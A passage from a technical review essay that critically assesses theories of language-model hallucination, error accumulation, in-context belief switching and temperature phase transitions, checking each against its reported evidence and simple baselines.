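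The two larger models reverse the pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.73 on HaluEval questions and 0.90 to 0.98 on TruthfulQA, and Mistral's intervals don't overlap either. Cherukuri and Varshney describe TruthfulQA scores as near random in all models, but their table shows a basin on TruthfulQA in five of the six. Each larger model had only 1,000 examples per data set, and they acknowledge that some runs kept few usable examples after filtering. More data might change these results, but for now the results from the largest models tested contradict the theory.

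### What the scores may be measuring

The perfect scores on MuSiQue come from layers 1 and 3. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine facts from several passages, and very little of that can have happened by layer 3, so a superficial difference between the classes is a more likely explanation. Cherukuri and Varshney don't explain how they built the false class. They used 4,834 examples, twice the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set, so each question probably appears once in each class. The false version might have an invented answer, or it might be the unanswerable version that MuSiQue provides, whose passages lack a necessary fact. Either method could create differences in length or wording that are unrelated to truth.

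HaluEval has a more specific problem. It pairs each of its 10,000 questions with a right answer and a false one that ChatGPT wrote on request. That makes 20,000 answers, which matches the number of examples in the study, so the models apparently read both answers and fabricated nothing themselves. The right answers are mostly short phrases, while many of the false ones are complete sentences. The final-token vector would then often belong to a full stop for false answers and to a name or number for right ones.

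That difference would be easy to detect by layer 3, which was the best layer for both small Llama models. It would also make the false vectors less varied than the true ones, which matches the measurements. Summaries end in full stops whether they are true or false, so they would lack this cue, which fits their low scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B should have no trouble recognizing a full stop. But it -explains the small models' results without assuming a basin, and comparing true and false answers of the same length and form would test it.

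The scoring method doesn't test the basin either, because it uses the averages of labelled true and false examples rather than the reference state. It also works on one layer at a time, which makes it an ordinary static classifier much like the difference-of-means rule. *From Noise to Narrative*, a study of the concepts that become active inside transformers, is more relevant to prompts that contain little information. As the input became less structured, the models activated more concepts, many of them coherent but insensitive to the input. The insensitivity agrees with the basin theory, but the growing variety is hard to reconcile with a collapse toward one default state.

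Cherukuri and Varshney also report causal evidence. Pushing the vectors toward the false average during generation raised the probability of hallucination, and pushing them the other way lowered it. However, a classifier trained on the same true and false vectors estimates this probability, so moving a vector toward the false average will usually raise it even if the text is no less accurate. The tests during generation also used only five prompts.

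### Runs that split after the first token

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, compares different answers to the same question rather than answers to different questions. He sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers, at a temperature of 0.7. A program labelled each completion correct, hallucinated or other by looking for certain words. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw three times and with a wrong answer, such as Yangon, 17 times.

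Most of the prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", split in this way. Prompts about invented things, such as "The Edict of Valstrom", more often led to fabrication every time or nearly every time.

Akarlar compared the next-token probabilities of correct and hallucinated runs from the same prompt. The probabilities were identical before the first token and differed sharply right after it in 23 of 25 prompts. He interprets this as immediate commitment to a basin. But the identical start is guaranteed because the prompt is the same, and any language model will give different probabilities once one run has written "Nay" and the other "Yang". Runs that start with different wrong words and then converge would be stronger evidence of an attractor.

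His main experiment swaps internal vectors between runs. He took the vector at the first generated token in one run, at a single layer, and put it into another run of the same prompt, which then continued from there. Each layer had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts:

| Swap | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated vector into a correct run (corruption) | 87.5% | 68.5% |
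| Correct vector into a hallucinated run (correction) | 33.3% | 16.0% |

As a control for correction, Akarlar inserted a vector from a correct run of a different prompt, which produced a correct answer 12.5% of the time. A vector from another hallucinated run of the same prompt also gave 12.5%, and sampling again without inserting a vector gave 10.4%. He concludes that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

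### Many wrong answers and one right one

Corruption could also be easier because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a swap only scrambles the run, so the model picks at random from ten plausible answers, one of which is right. The swap would then corrupt 90% of correct runs and fix 10% of hallucinated ones, without any attractor. The 12.5% from unrelated vectors is close to the 10% this explanation predicts.

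The experiment can't rule this out because all its controls are for correction. A control for corruption would insert a vector from another correct run, or from an unrelated prompt, into a correct run. If that also corrupted about two thirds of the answers, the cause would be the disruption rather than the hallucinated content.

This control is especially important because of the prompts chosen. Across the 27 prompts that split, 55% of the original completions were hallucinated and 32% were correct. The eight prompts used for swapping, which Akarlar doesn't name, seem to have been harder, since only 10.4% of answers were correct when they were sampled again. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers originally averaged 16% correct, with about three quarters or more of their completions hallucinated. If a swap merely made the model answer as it usually does on such prompts, the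 corruption rate could exceed the measured average of 68.5%.

The peaks are also less impressive than they look, because each is the highest rate among 28 layers. If every layer had the same 16% chance of correction, the highest rate would be a third or more about 55% of the time. The same calculation for corruption gives about a 58% chance of a peak of 87.5% or more. When Akarlar repeated the swap at layer 20 in other parts of the study, corruption was between 58% and 67%, and correction was 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% or 33.3%, depending on the series.

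This variation also weakens his evidence for a deep basin. In one series, the correction rate rose from 12.5% with a one-step swap to 33.3% with swaps over four steps, but another series reached 33.3% with one step. Akarlar describes the results for the best layers as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, which would be enough to settle most of these questions.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) offers an explanation that involves only a single decoding step. In many wrong answers from instruction-tuned models, the model had given the correct concept substantial probability, and this became more common as models got larger. These cases differed from correct answers in how the probability was divided among wordings. For example, the correct answer might have three wordings with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 15%, while a wrong answer has one wording with 45%.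 Greedy decoding then picks the wrong answer even though the correct concept is more likely overall, so a model can make this kind of error without being trapped in an attractor.

### A forecast from the prompt

One part of Akarlar's study comes close to a forecast. He trained a linear probe on the prompt's final vector, which the model computes before it generates anything. The probe's predictions for held-out prompts correlated at 0.78 with how often the model hallucinated. The probe also separated prompts that mostly led to hallucination from the others, with an AUROC of up to 0.94.

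However, the probe mainly detects the type of prompt. Within the invented-entity and false-premise categories, the correlation was slightly negative, and across 14 factual questions it was 0.45. Akarlar acknowledges this and suggests that the prompt selects one of a few regimes. Simply predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category works better than the probe, with a correlation of about 0.84 when calculated from the counts in his appendix.

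He also found that a direction in the vectors could identify hallucinated runs with about 80% accuracy, but removing it didn't prevent hallucination. Later computation rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. Akarlar attributes this to a curved basin boundary that a push in one direction doesn't cross. The direction might instead reflect the hallucination without causing it, in which case removing it would have no effect even in a model without basins.

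### A change of regime in Whisper

*From Dispersion to Attraction* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) applies attractor theory to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which sometimes transcribes words nobody spoke. Whisper's decoder, the part that writes text, attends to both the audio and the words it has already written. The theory tracks how strongly the decoder's final state depends on the audio, using two properties of each layer. The first, σ, is the most the layer can stretch a vector. The second, κ, is how well the direction the layer amplifies most lines up with the direction the next layer amplifies most. The layer's gain is σ times the absolute value of κ.

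If the gain is below 1 in every layer, audio information from early layers fades. Almost all of the audio's influence ends up in a single direction if the gain is at least 1, the alignment is nearly perfect, and several further conditions hold. Viakhirev and colleagues call this rank-one collapse. It differs from the rank collapse of token vectors because it concerns the network's sensitivity to the audio. They expect small models to fail because audio information fades, and large ones because of rank-one collapse.

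Model size does not appear in the theorem. The link to scale depends on the alignment, which would average only 0.022 for random directions in the 1,280 dimensions of the largest model. Training would have to raise it almost to 1, but Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effective rank of each layer's activity instead of the alignment.

They compared 5,559 clean speech clips with versions that they had stretched, mixed with other speakers or covered in noise, and kept only cases with a word error rate above 50%. These are the changes in effective rank from clean to distorted audio:

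| Part of the model | Tiny | Small | Large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the audio | −12.0% | −13.4% | −4.7% |
| Attention to earlier words | −0.1% | +0.4% | −2.3% |

The larger falls in the first row fit the idea that smaller models lose contact with the audio. But the evidence for rank-one collapse in the large model is the 2.3% fall in the second row. That would reduce an effective rank of 40 to about 39, while a collapse to one would be a 97.5% fall. With only the ten strongest directions counted, the rank didn't fall at all.

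Large-v3-turbo is also a poor choice for testing a theory about depth, because OpenAI made it by cutting a larger model's decoder from 32 layers to four, the same number as Tiny and fewer than Small's 12. The experiment also lacks a comparison with distorted clips that Whisper transcribed correctly, so the changes could come from the distortion rather than from hallucination.

### Two linear rules for true and false text

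The best detection scores among the dynamical approaches come from a method that doesn't use the language model's internal states. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) pass a finished text through a separate embedding model, which turns each token into a vector. They then treat the sequence of vectors as a path and test which of two rules predicts that path better.

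The rules come from Koopman operator theory, which replaces a complicated rule for a system's state with a linear rule for measurements of that state. An exact linear rule generally needs infinitely many measurements, so researchers approximate it with finitely many. Wilson and Akrout use 500 numbers for each token, plus some products and powers of those numbers. They fit one matrix to texts labelled as true and another to texts labelled as false, so that each predicts the next vector as well as possible.

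Suppose each token is represented by one number, and each rule predicts the next number from the current one. The true rule multiplies by 0.5 and the false rule by 0.9. For the sequence 1, 0.6, 0.3, the true rule's errors are 0.1 and 0, and the false rule's are 0.3 and 0.24. The detector computes a combined error for each rule, the square root of the sum of its squared errors, which is 0.10 for the true rule and 0.38 for the false rule. The true rule fits better, so the detector classifies the text as true. In practice, the cutoff for the difference between the combined errors can be adjusted.

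On HaluEval summaries, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.999, depending on the embedding model, and the best version classified 99.3% of texts correctly. Cherukuri and Varshney got 0.51 to 0.68 on the same data set and attributed the overlap between correct and hallucinated summaries to the many valid forms a summary can take. Since another method separates the two almost perfectly, the overlap must come from their method rather than the task.

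But the result may have little to do with truth, because a detector could score very well on HaluEval by distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. ChatGPT wrote the false summaries in HaluEval, while the true ones were written by humans and published with the news articles. *Representations Matter*, an earlier study that used a related technique, found that paths through generated text had a simpler structure than paths through reference text.

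Results are much more modest on the other data sets, where this shortcut is less likely. WikiBio contains biographies that a language model wrote, with a human label for each sentence. For finding false sentences, the best version had an area under the precision–recall curve of 85.3, compared with 82.0 for SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers agree, and 73.0 for random guessing. On FELM, which covers subjects such as mathematics and science, the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false sentences) was 68.4%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4 as a judge. Wilson and Akrout chose the cutoff that gave the highest balanced accuracy, so the small advantage on FELM might disappear with a cutoff fixed in advance.

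### Whether the order of the tokens matters

Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, explain why following a path could reveal more than looking at its points separately. For example, one system might multiply its state by 0.9 at each step and another by −0.9, with equal random noise. Over a long time, both systems visit any given range of values equally often. A single value therefore can't identify the system, but two consecutive values often can, because the first system's state tends to keep its sign and the second's tends to reverse it.

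This shows that order can matter, but not that it matters in fabricated text. The proof of a minimum error rate for static methods applies to a classifier that sees one token vector. But a static classifier can also combine evidence from every token in a text, and if true and false vectors differ even slightly on average, it will become more reliable as the text gets longer.

Akrout and Wilson prove that, under certain assumptions, their detector's error falls exponentially with length and the separation of its scores grows with the square root of length. They found this square-root growth on HaluEval with three embedding models. However, separation grows the same way for almost any score that adds up small, roughly independent pieces of evidence, so the finding doesn't favour a dynamical explanation.

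A direct test would shuffle the token vectors of each text, refit both rules and measure how much accuracy falls. Another would train a static classifier on the averages of the same vectors. Neither paper reports either test. The embedding method also makes it harder to interpret the path as the model's dynamics. In the most accurate version, each token's vector depends on later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the path doesn't record how the text unfolded.

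Other detectors follow the vectors inside the language model. *ICR Probe* (2025) measures how much attention and the MLP contribute to each layer's update, and *HD-NDEs* fits differential equations to the changing vectors. *HD-NDEs* argues that static classifiers struggle when a false statement comes early or in the middle of an answer, which is plausible for a classifier that sees only the end. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* reports better results than existing uncertainty methods on several question-answering data sets.

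These results suggest that changes across layers contain useful information, but a classifier can use it whether or not the model has attractors. The pattern of change may also differ between models. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models on both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In three of them, the vectors for the two answers rotated away from each other while keeping nearly the same length, but this did not happen in Qwen2 1.5B.

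### Probes and semantic entropy

A linear probe is the obvious baseline for any detector that uses internal vectors. Like the basin and Koopman detectors, it needs labelled examples, but it requires no theory of how the vectors move. Yeats (2026) reports that even small probes consistently detected tool calls with wrong values in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Cherukuri and Varshney's detector is a simple static classifier, so its scores serve better as a baseline for dynamical methods than as evidence for them.

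Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and co-authors presented in *Nature* in 2024, is a way to detect fabrication without labelled examples. It samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the entropy is 0.50. If all ten mean different things, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests the model is guessing. The method can't detect a falsehood the model repeats every time, so it should work better for invented details than for common misconceptions.

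None of the attractor studies compares its detector with semantic entropy on the same examples. Akarlar already has 20 completions of each of the 61 prompts, so one could easily calculate the entropy for each prompt and test whether it predicts the hallucination rate better than the internal vectors do. Entropy would have to predict the rate within each category, where the probe mostly failed.

### The statistical account

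*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) explains fabrication without referring to a model's internal states. It relates writing a valid answer to the easier task of recognizing one. A model that assigns sensible probabilities to answers can also judge them, by accepting those to which it gives enough probability. If it often judges wrongly, it must also generate errors, at a rate at least about twice its error rate in judging, minus a correction that is small when each question has far more plausible wrong answers than right ones.

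For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the training data can be used to predict a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has finished its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many others the data missed entirely. Later training can reduce errors by teaching the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimize for them reward guessing.

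Unlike the attractor reading of Akarlar's swaps, this account also includes the imbalance between right and wrong answers in the explanation. It fits his prompts about invented things too. The training data can't contain the contents of an edict that never existed, and unless the model says the edict is invented, whatever it writes will be false. In his sample, 89% of the completions for these prompts were hallucinated.

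Both kinds of theory could be right, because they explain different things. The statistical account gives a minimum error rate for a class of facts, but it doesn't predict how a particular answer will unfold. An attractor theory might do that, for instance by predicting which of several equally rare facts a model will get wrong. Neither Akarlar nor Cherukuri and Varshney accounted for how often the relevant facts appear in the training data, so their results can't show whether a basin predicts anything that rarity doesn't.

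## Simpler models that predict error rates and switching points

The statistical account of fabrication gives a minimum error rate without following a model's internal state. Some theories of other failures also leave out the motion of individual tokens. Researchers instead describe a model's behaviour with a few numbers fitted to its output, then use them to calculate how often the model will fail or when it will switch from one behaviour to another.

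### Small errors and a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula with two fitted numbers for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. The formula applies to tasks that have exactly one right answer and repeat a simple step on a small set of symbols, such as adding long numbers.

They compare the language model with an ideal transformer that never makes a mistake on the task. The real model's attention differs slightly from the ideal, for example by giving some weight to irrelevant tokens, so its final vector differs from the ideal one by a small error vector. The model outputs a wrong token when the length of this error vector exceeds a threshold τ.

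The error can point toward several plausible wrong tokens, and q is the number of such directions. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error in an answer has a random component in each direction, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σc. Here c is the length of the task, and σ is the typical error that each token adds. The whole answer is right only if even the largest error stays below the threshold, so

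accuracy = Pr( Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_q² < q / (r c²) ), where r = qσ²/τ²

and the Zs are independent standard normal numbers. (The paper writes this probability as an incomplete gamma function, which also allows q to be a fraction.) The noise rate r is easiest to understand through its square root, which is the typical error per token as a share of the threshold. At a length of 1/√r, the typical total error is as large as the threshold.

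The formula depends heavily on the assumption that errors grow in proportion to c. Independent errors would partly cancel and grow only like √c. Raju and Netrapalli argue that errors align because these tasks contain few distinct symbols, so a model with a small error on the digit 7 may repeat it at every 7. If each token adds 1% of the threshold, aligned errors reach it after 100 tokens and independent errors only after 10,000. Proportional growth must eventually stop, because attention takes an average, and the error in an average cannot exceed the spread of the vectors being averaged.

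### A worked example

With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

The table uses r = 0.0001, so each token adds an error equal to 1% of the threshold. For comparison, the last column gives every token an independent 0.46% chance of failure, which produces the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Accuracy under the formula | Accuracy with a constant error rate |
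|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays close to perfect up to a length of about 50 and then falls steeply, even though the error per token stays constant. On short tasks, the model discards any error below the threshold each time it chooses the right token.

Accuracy falls more steeply with length when q is larger. With many error directions, the total error varies less between problems, so most problems of the same length have the same outcome. At length 200, accuracy is 22% for q = 2 and 0.2% for q = 14.

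### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with step-by-step reasoning turned on. They used eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length and model. In the nested linear transformations task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by one listed value and adds another. In the dynamic programming task, it chooses numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours.

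The fitted noise rates imply these values of 1/√r, the length by which accuracy has fallen to between 55% and 73%, depending on q:

| Task | Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Nested linear transformations | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Dynamic programming | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Decimal addition | 16 | 16 | Formula fails |
| Decimal addition with a prescribed algorithm | 24 | 32 | 21 |
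| Binary addition | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplication by 7,869 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The curves matched the measured accuracy well in nearly every case. The formula overestimated Flash's accuracy in reversing short lists, and it failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where errors followed no regular pattern. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they rewrote the prompt to prescribe one method and avoid the word "addition", Pro's results followed the formula. This result makes their explanation more credible, but it also means that the formula can fail without warning when a model changes its method.

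Nobody can yet calculate r or q from a model's weights, so they have to be fitted separately for each model and prompt. The fitted values do not carry over well from one task to another. Pro's noise rate is about 160 times as high for multiplication as for reversing a list. The ranking of the models also changes between tasks. Flash stays accurate more than twice as long as DeepSeek R1 on nested transformations, but not as long on addition with a prescribed algorithm.

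Raju and Netrapalli fitted each curve to all the lengths they had tested, so the close match does not show that the curve can predict accuracy on longer tasks. Testing that would require fitting r and q to short tasks only, which would be difficult because short tasks produce so few errors. In the worked example, a test of 200 problems of length 40 would show no errors about two thirds of the time. Raju and Netrapalli reject the constant error rate as a poor fit, but that rule has only one adjustable number. Another S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers would be a fairer comparison.

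### What the two numbers mean

A good fit does not confirm the mechanism, and the fitted values of q are hard to reconcile with it. In nested transformations, every result is a whole number from −9 to 9, so the same wrong answers are possible for all three models. Yet q is 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Pro. In binary addition, only one wrong digit is possible in each place, but q ranges from 5.2 to 9.5. Other kinds of error are possible, because one token can hold several digits and a model can leave digits out. Still, q is clearly not a count of wrong symbols. For Pro's addition with a prescribed algorithm, q is 0.56, which is less than one direction.

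The data also cannot show whether errors are aligned or independent. Raju and Netrapalli report an average misfit of 0.49 under either assumption. They prefer to assume aligned errors because the resulting values of q are smaller and, in their view, easier to interpret.

Their explanation suggests that labeling each symbol would reduce errors by making the symbols easier for attention to find. For multiplication, they had Flash turn each number into a polynomial, so that every digit came with its place value. This raised 1/√r from about 7 digits to 16, which was higher than Pro's value with the original prompt. But the new prompt also broke the work into more steps and told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

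### Whether reasoning collapses

In 2025, Shojaee and co-authors reported that reasoning models suddenly failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size, and suggested that the models' reasoning had collapsed. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

Raju and Netrapalli gave the model a rule that determined every move, so it did not need to find a strategy. They labelled the disks in random order so that it could not recite a memorized solution. They always used ten disks and changed only the number of moves requested. Accuracy still fell steeply as that number grew, along the curve the formula describes.

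The experiment is good evidence against the claim that a sudden collapse must be a failure of reasoning, because a model that only has to follow instructions can collapse in the same way. It does not prove that accumulated noise caused the original failures, since models in those tests may also have had trouble finding a strategy. It also does not show that the noise comes from attention, which alone could not explain some of the copying and counting failures discussed earlier.

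Raju and Netrapalli make a similar argument about a 2023 study by Dziri and co-authors, who suggested that transformers cannot compute functions built from many simpler ones. Nested linear transformations are built this way, and all three models computed them accurately when only a few were nested. A model that writes down intermediate steps can also compute functions that it cannot compute in a single pass.

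### Error rates in agents

A constant error rate is still the usual starting assumption for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested it on 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts a fall to about 34%, so some models probably did better than they would have with independent errors.

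*Beyond pass@1* attributes the steeper declines to agents that persist in a mistake instead of recovering. Persistence can matter only if the agent could have recovered, because later errors make no difference when a single error ruins the task. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which could make the declines steeper.

Other evidence also suggests that errors are not independent. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that on most tasks, models, including reasoning models, were less likely to get the next part of an answer right if they had made more mistakes earlier. Hard problems could produce the same pattern by causing both early and late mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that earlier errors had contributed to roughly 20%, 33%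 and 48% of the failures. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It adds that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what makes them go wrong.

### How many examples change a model's behaviour

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict a switch between two behaviours. They study switches caused by examples of the new behaviour in the prompt and by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors at one layer.

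They treat the model as if it held a belief about which behaviour is called for, and measure this belief in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of the new behaviour divided by the probability of the old one). Examples and steering both add to the log-odds:

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of steering, and γ is the strength of the evidence from examples. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, makes each example count for less than the one before, as earlier experiments found. If the model represents the behaviour along a single direction, steering adds a constant amount, because moving a vector along that direction has the same effect whatever the prompt contains.

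The two behaviours are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, so the switching point is

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model shows the new behaviour about 2% of the time with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with 16 and 88% with 36. Steering with m = 1 lowers the switching point from 16 examples to nine, and m = −1 raises it to 25. The change is gradual in this case, although it can look abrupt on a logarithmic scale.

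### Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit

The main tests used five personas that chat models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 answers matching one persona, followed by a new yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a certain statement. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the persona's answer at 25 different example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 prompts for each combination.

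They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona. To test the formula, they left out groups of two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the missing results. These are the correlations between predictions and measurements:

| Model | All probabilities | Switching points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
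| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after fewer examples. It was 0.96 on a task where a model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and 0.87 for harmless traits that the models already tended to show.

These predictions were tested on results that were not used to set the constants, unlike the fits of the two-parameter error formula. But most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had measured with the same numbers of examples. Averaging the results for the nearest strengths might do almost as well, and the paper does not report that comparison. A correlation can also hide systematic errors, since it would be perfect even if every predicted switching point were twice the true one.

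The formula works only in a limited range. With very strong steering, the models' answers approached chance even after many examples, and the strength at which this began differed between personas. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, so it does not predict whether a particular prompt will cause a switch. Johnson and Huo's tipping formula aims to make that prediction from the prompt's vectors alone, whereas this formula requires many measurements of the same behaviour in the same model.

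Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a different task in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced random walks on a grid or a ring of 16 words, and asked it to continue them. The S-shaped curve was still useful, but they had to refit its constants and add others, for a total of eight. They also replaced the initial leaning with one that penalizes complicated graphs, and found that the model needed more evidence for the grid, which has more connections. However, they tested only two graphs, so any other difference between them could explain this result. Their measurements of the model's internals suggested that it both inferred the overall graph and copied earlier steps, so a good fit to the belief formula does not mean that the model is only updating a belief.

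### Phase transitions and decoding temperature

Decoding temperature is the simplest setting that can change the character of a model's text. Small models often repeat themselves at low temperatures and write nonsense at high ones. Several physicists have asked whether a phase transition separates these two behaviors, like the one a magnet goes through when it is heated and loses its magnetism. A phase transition is sharp only in an infinitely large system, so researchers look for changes that become sharper as texts get longer.

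*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) analyses 10,000 texts that Pythia-160M generated at each temperature and length, starting from an empty prompt. The study replaced every word with its part of speech and measured how strongly proper nouns correlated with later proper nouns. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero. At 1.6 it faded quickly with distance, and at 1 it faded slowly, following a power law, as it does in human writing.

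Nakaishi and colleagues also added up these links over whole texts. Below a temperature of about 1, the total grew in proportion to text length, and above 1 it levelled off. Texts generated below that temperature contained repetitions of many lengths. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages, which is good evidence of a real change in the statistics of the text.

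They conclude that human language lies at a critical point between repetition and disorder. Part of their evidence is that Pythia matches human text best at a temperature of 1. But training adjusts a model to match its training text at that temperature, so we would expect this result with or without a phase transition.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, weaken another part of the argument, the idea that power laws in language point to a special temperature. They built an artificial language in which each text grows from a branching tree, and calculated the exact probability of every next token. The link between two tokens weakened with distance as a power law at all the temperatures they tested, with no sign of a transition in sequences of up to about 1,000 tokens. Each doubling of the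 distance between two tokens puts their common ancestor about one level higher in the tree. If each level halves the strength of the link, then doubling the distance halves it too, which is a power law. Power laws in language may therefore come from its hierarchical structure, without any special temperature. This result doesn't explain away the change that Nakaishi and colleagues measured in trained models.

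### Where the transition lies

Other studies put the transition at different temperatures. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for temperatures at which the probabilities of ten-token continuations changed fastest. For one prompt, Pythia-70M had two such temperatures, about 0.02 and 0.5, but the results depended strongly on the prompt. They describe the upper one as a crossover, a gradual change that is not a true phase transition. They found a similar change in a simple program that picks words by overall frequency and ignores context, so this kind of change does not require interaction between words.

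In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), Sun and Haghighat measured the average inner product between token vectors in texts of 1,024 tokens. They found a transition at a sampling temperature of about 1.2 in six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Below the transition, these models wrote meaningful text, whereas Nakaishi and colleagues found repetitive text in Pythia. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model that answered questions about shopping choices became erratic only at temperatures above 1.8.

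These numbers come from different models, prompts and measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict. But none of these theories provides a way to calculate the temperature for a new model. Someone first has to generate many texts at many temperatures, which already shows where the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The result seems to carry over well to other sizes within one family of models.

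A transition temperature is also a poor guide to whether a model's answers are correct. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found no significant change in the accuracy of nine models between temperatures of 0 and 1. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested engineering problems over the same range. As the temperature rose, the accuracy of two Gemma 4 models barely changed, while that of the smaller ministral-3 fell from 54% to 42%. If low temperatures had trapped these models in repetition, raising the temperature should have improved their accuracy. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that modern models can finish ordinary tasks before repetition sets in. They propose using the temperature to predict an upper limit on how long a model can write normally, but they have not yet done so.

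## What the successful and unsuccessful predictions have in common

The table compares nine of the theories covered so far. "In advance" means the researchers fixed the prediction before seeing the cases they tested it on.

| Theory | Clock | Prediction | In advance? | Largest model tested | Baseline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token clustering | Layers | Tokens merge and the energy E never falls | Yes | GPT-2 XL | Untrained networks | Description |
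| Blurring in long prompts | Layers | Models miscopy and miscount long, repetitive inputs | Partly, since the failures were already known | GPT-5.5 | None | Description |
| Hallucination basins | Layers | False answers stand apart when a question has one right answer | Partly, since it needs labelled answers | Llama-3.1-8B | None | Classification |
| Linear rules for true and false text | Tokens | Which finished texts are false | No | Reads finished text only | SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4 | Classification |
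| Tipping formula | Tokens | Whether bad output comes immediately or later | Yes, after one generated token | Pythia-12B | Always "immediately" | Between classification and forecast |
| Loops in reasoning models | Tokens | Harder problems cause more loops | Yes, after trial runs | 32-billion-parameter Qwen | None | Forecast without a baseline |
| Paraphrase cycles | Whole texts | Easily reversed tasks alternate between two versions | Yes | GPT-4o | None | Forecast without a baseline |
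| Accumulating errors | None (uses task length) | Accuracy follows a curve with two constants | No, fitted afterwards | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Constant error rate | Description |
| Belief formula | None (uses number of examples) | Where behaviour switches at new steering strengths | Yes, after fitting | Llama-3.1-70B | None | Forecast without a baseline |

No theory in the table has both predicted new cases in advance and clearly beaten a simple baseline, which is what a forecast requires. The three that come closest are about loops in reasoning models, paraphrase cycles and the belief formula. They predict averages or the behaviour of a whole kind of task, and none of them calculates its prediction from the positions of token vectors. The theories that do start from those positions have mostly stopped at description or classification. (The table omits the theory of which new networks can learn,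 because it forecasts how training will go and not what a trained model will write.)

### Changing layers and limited depth

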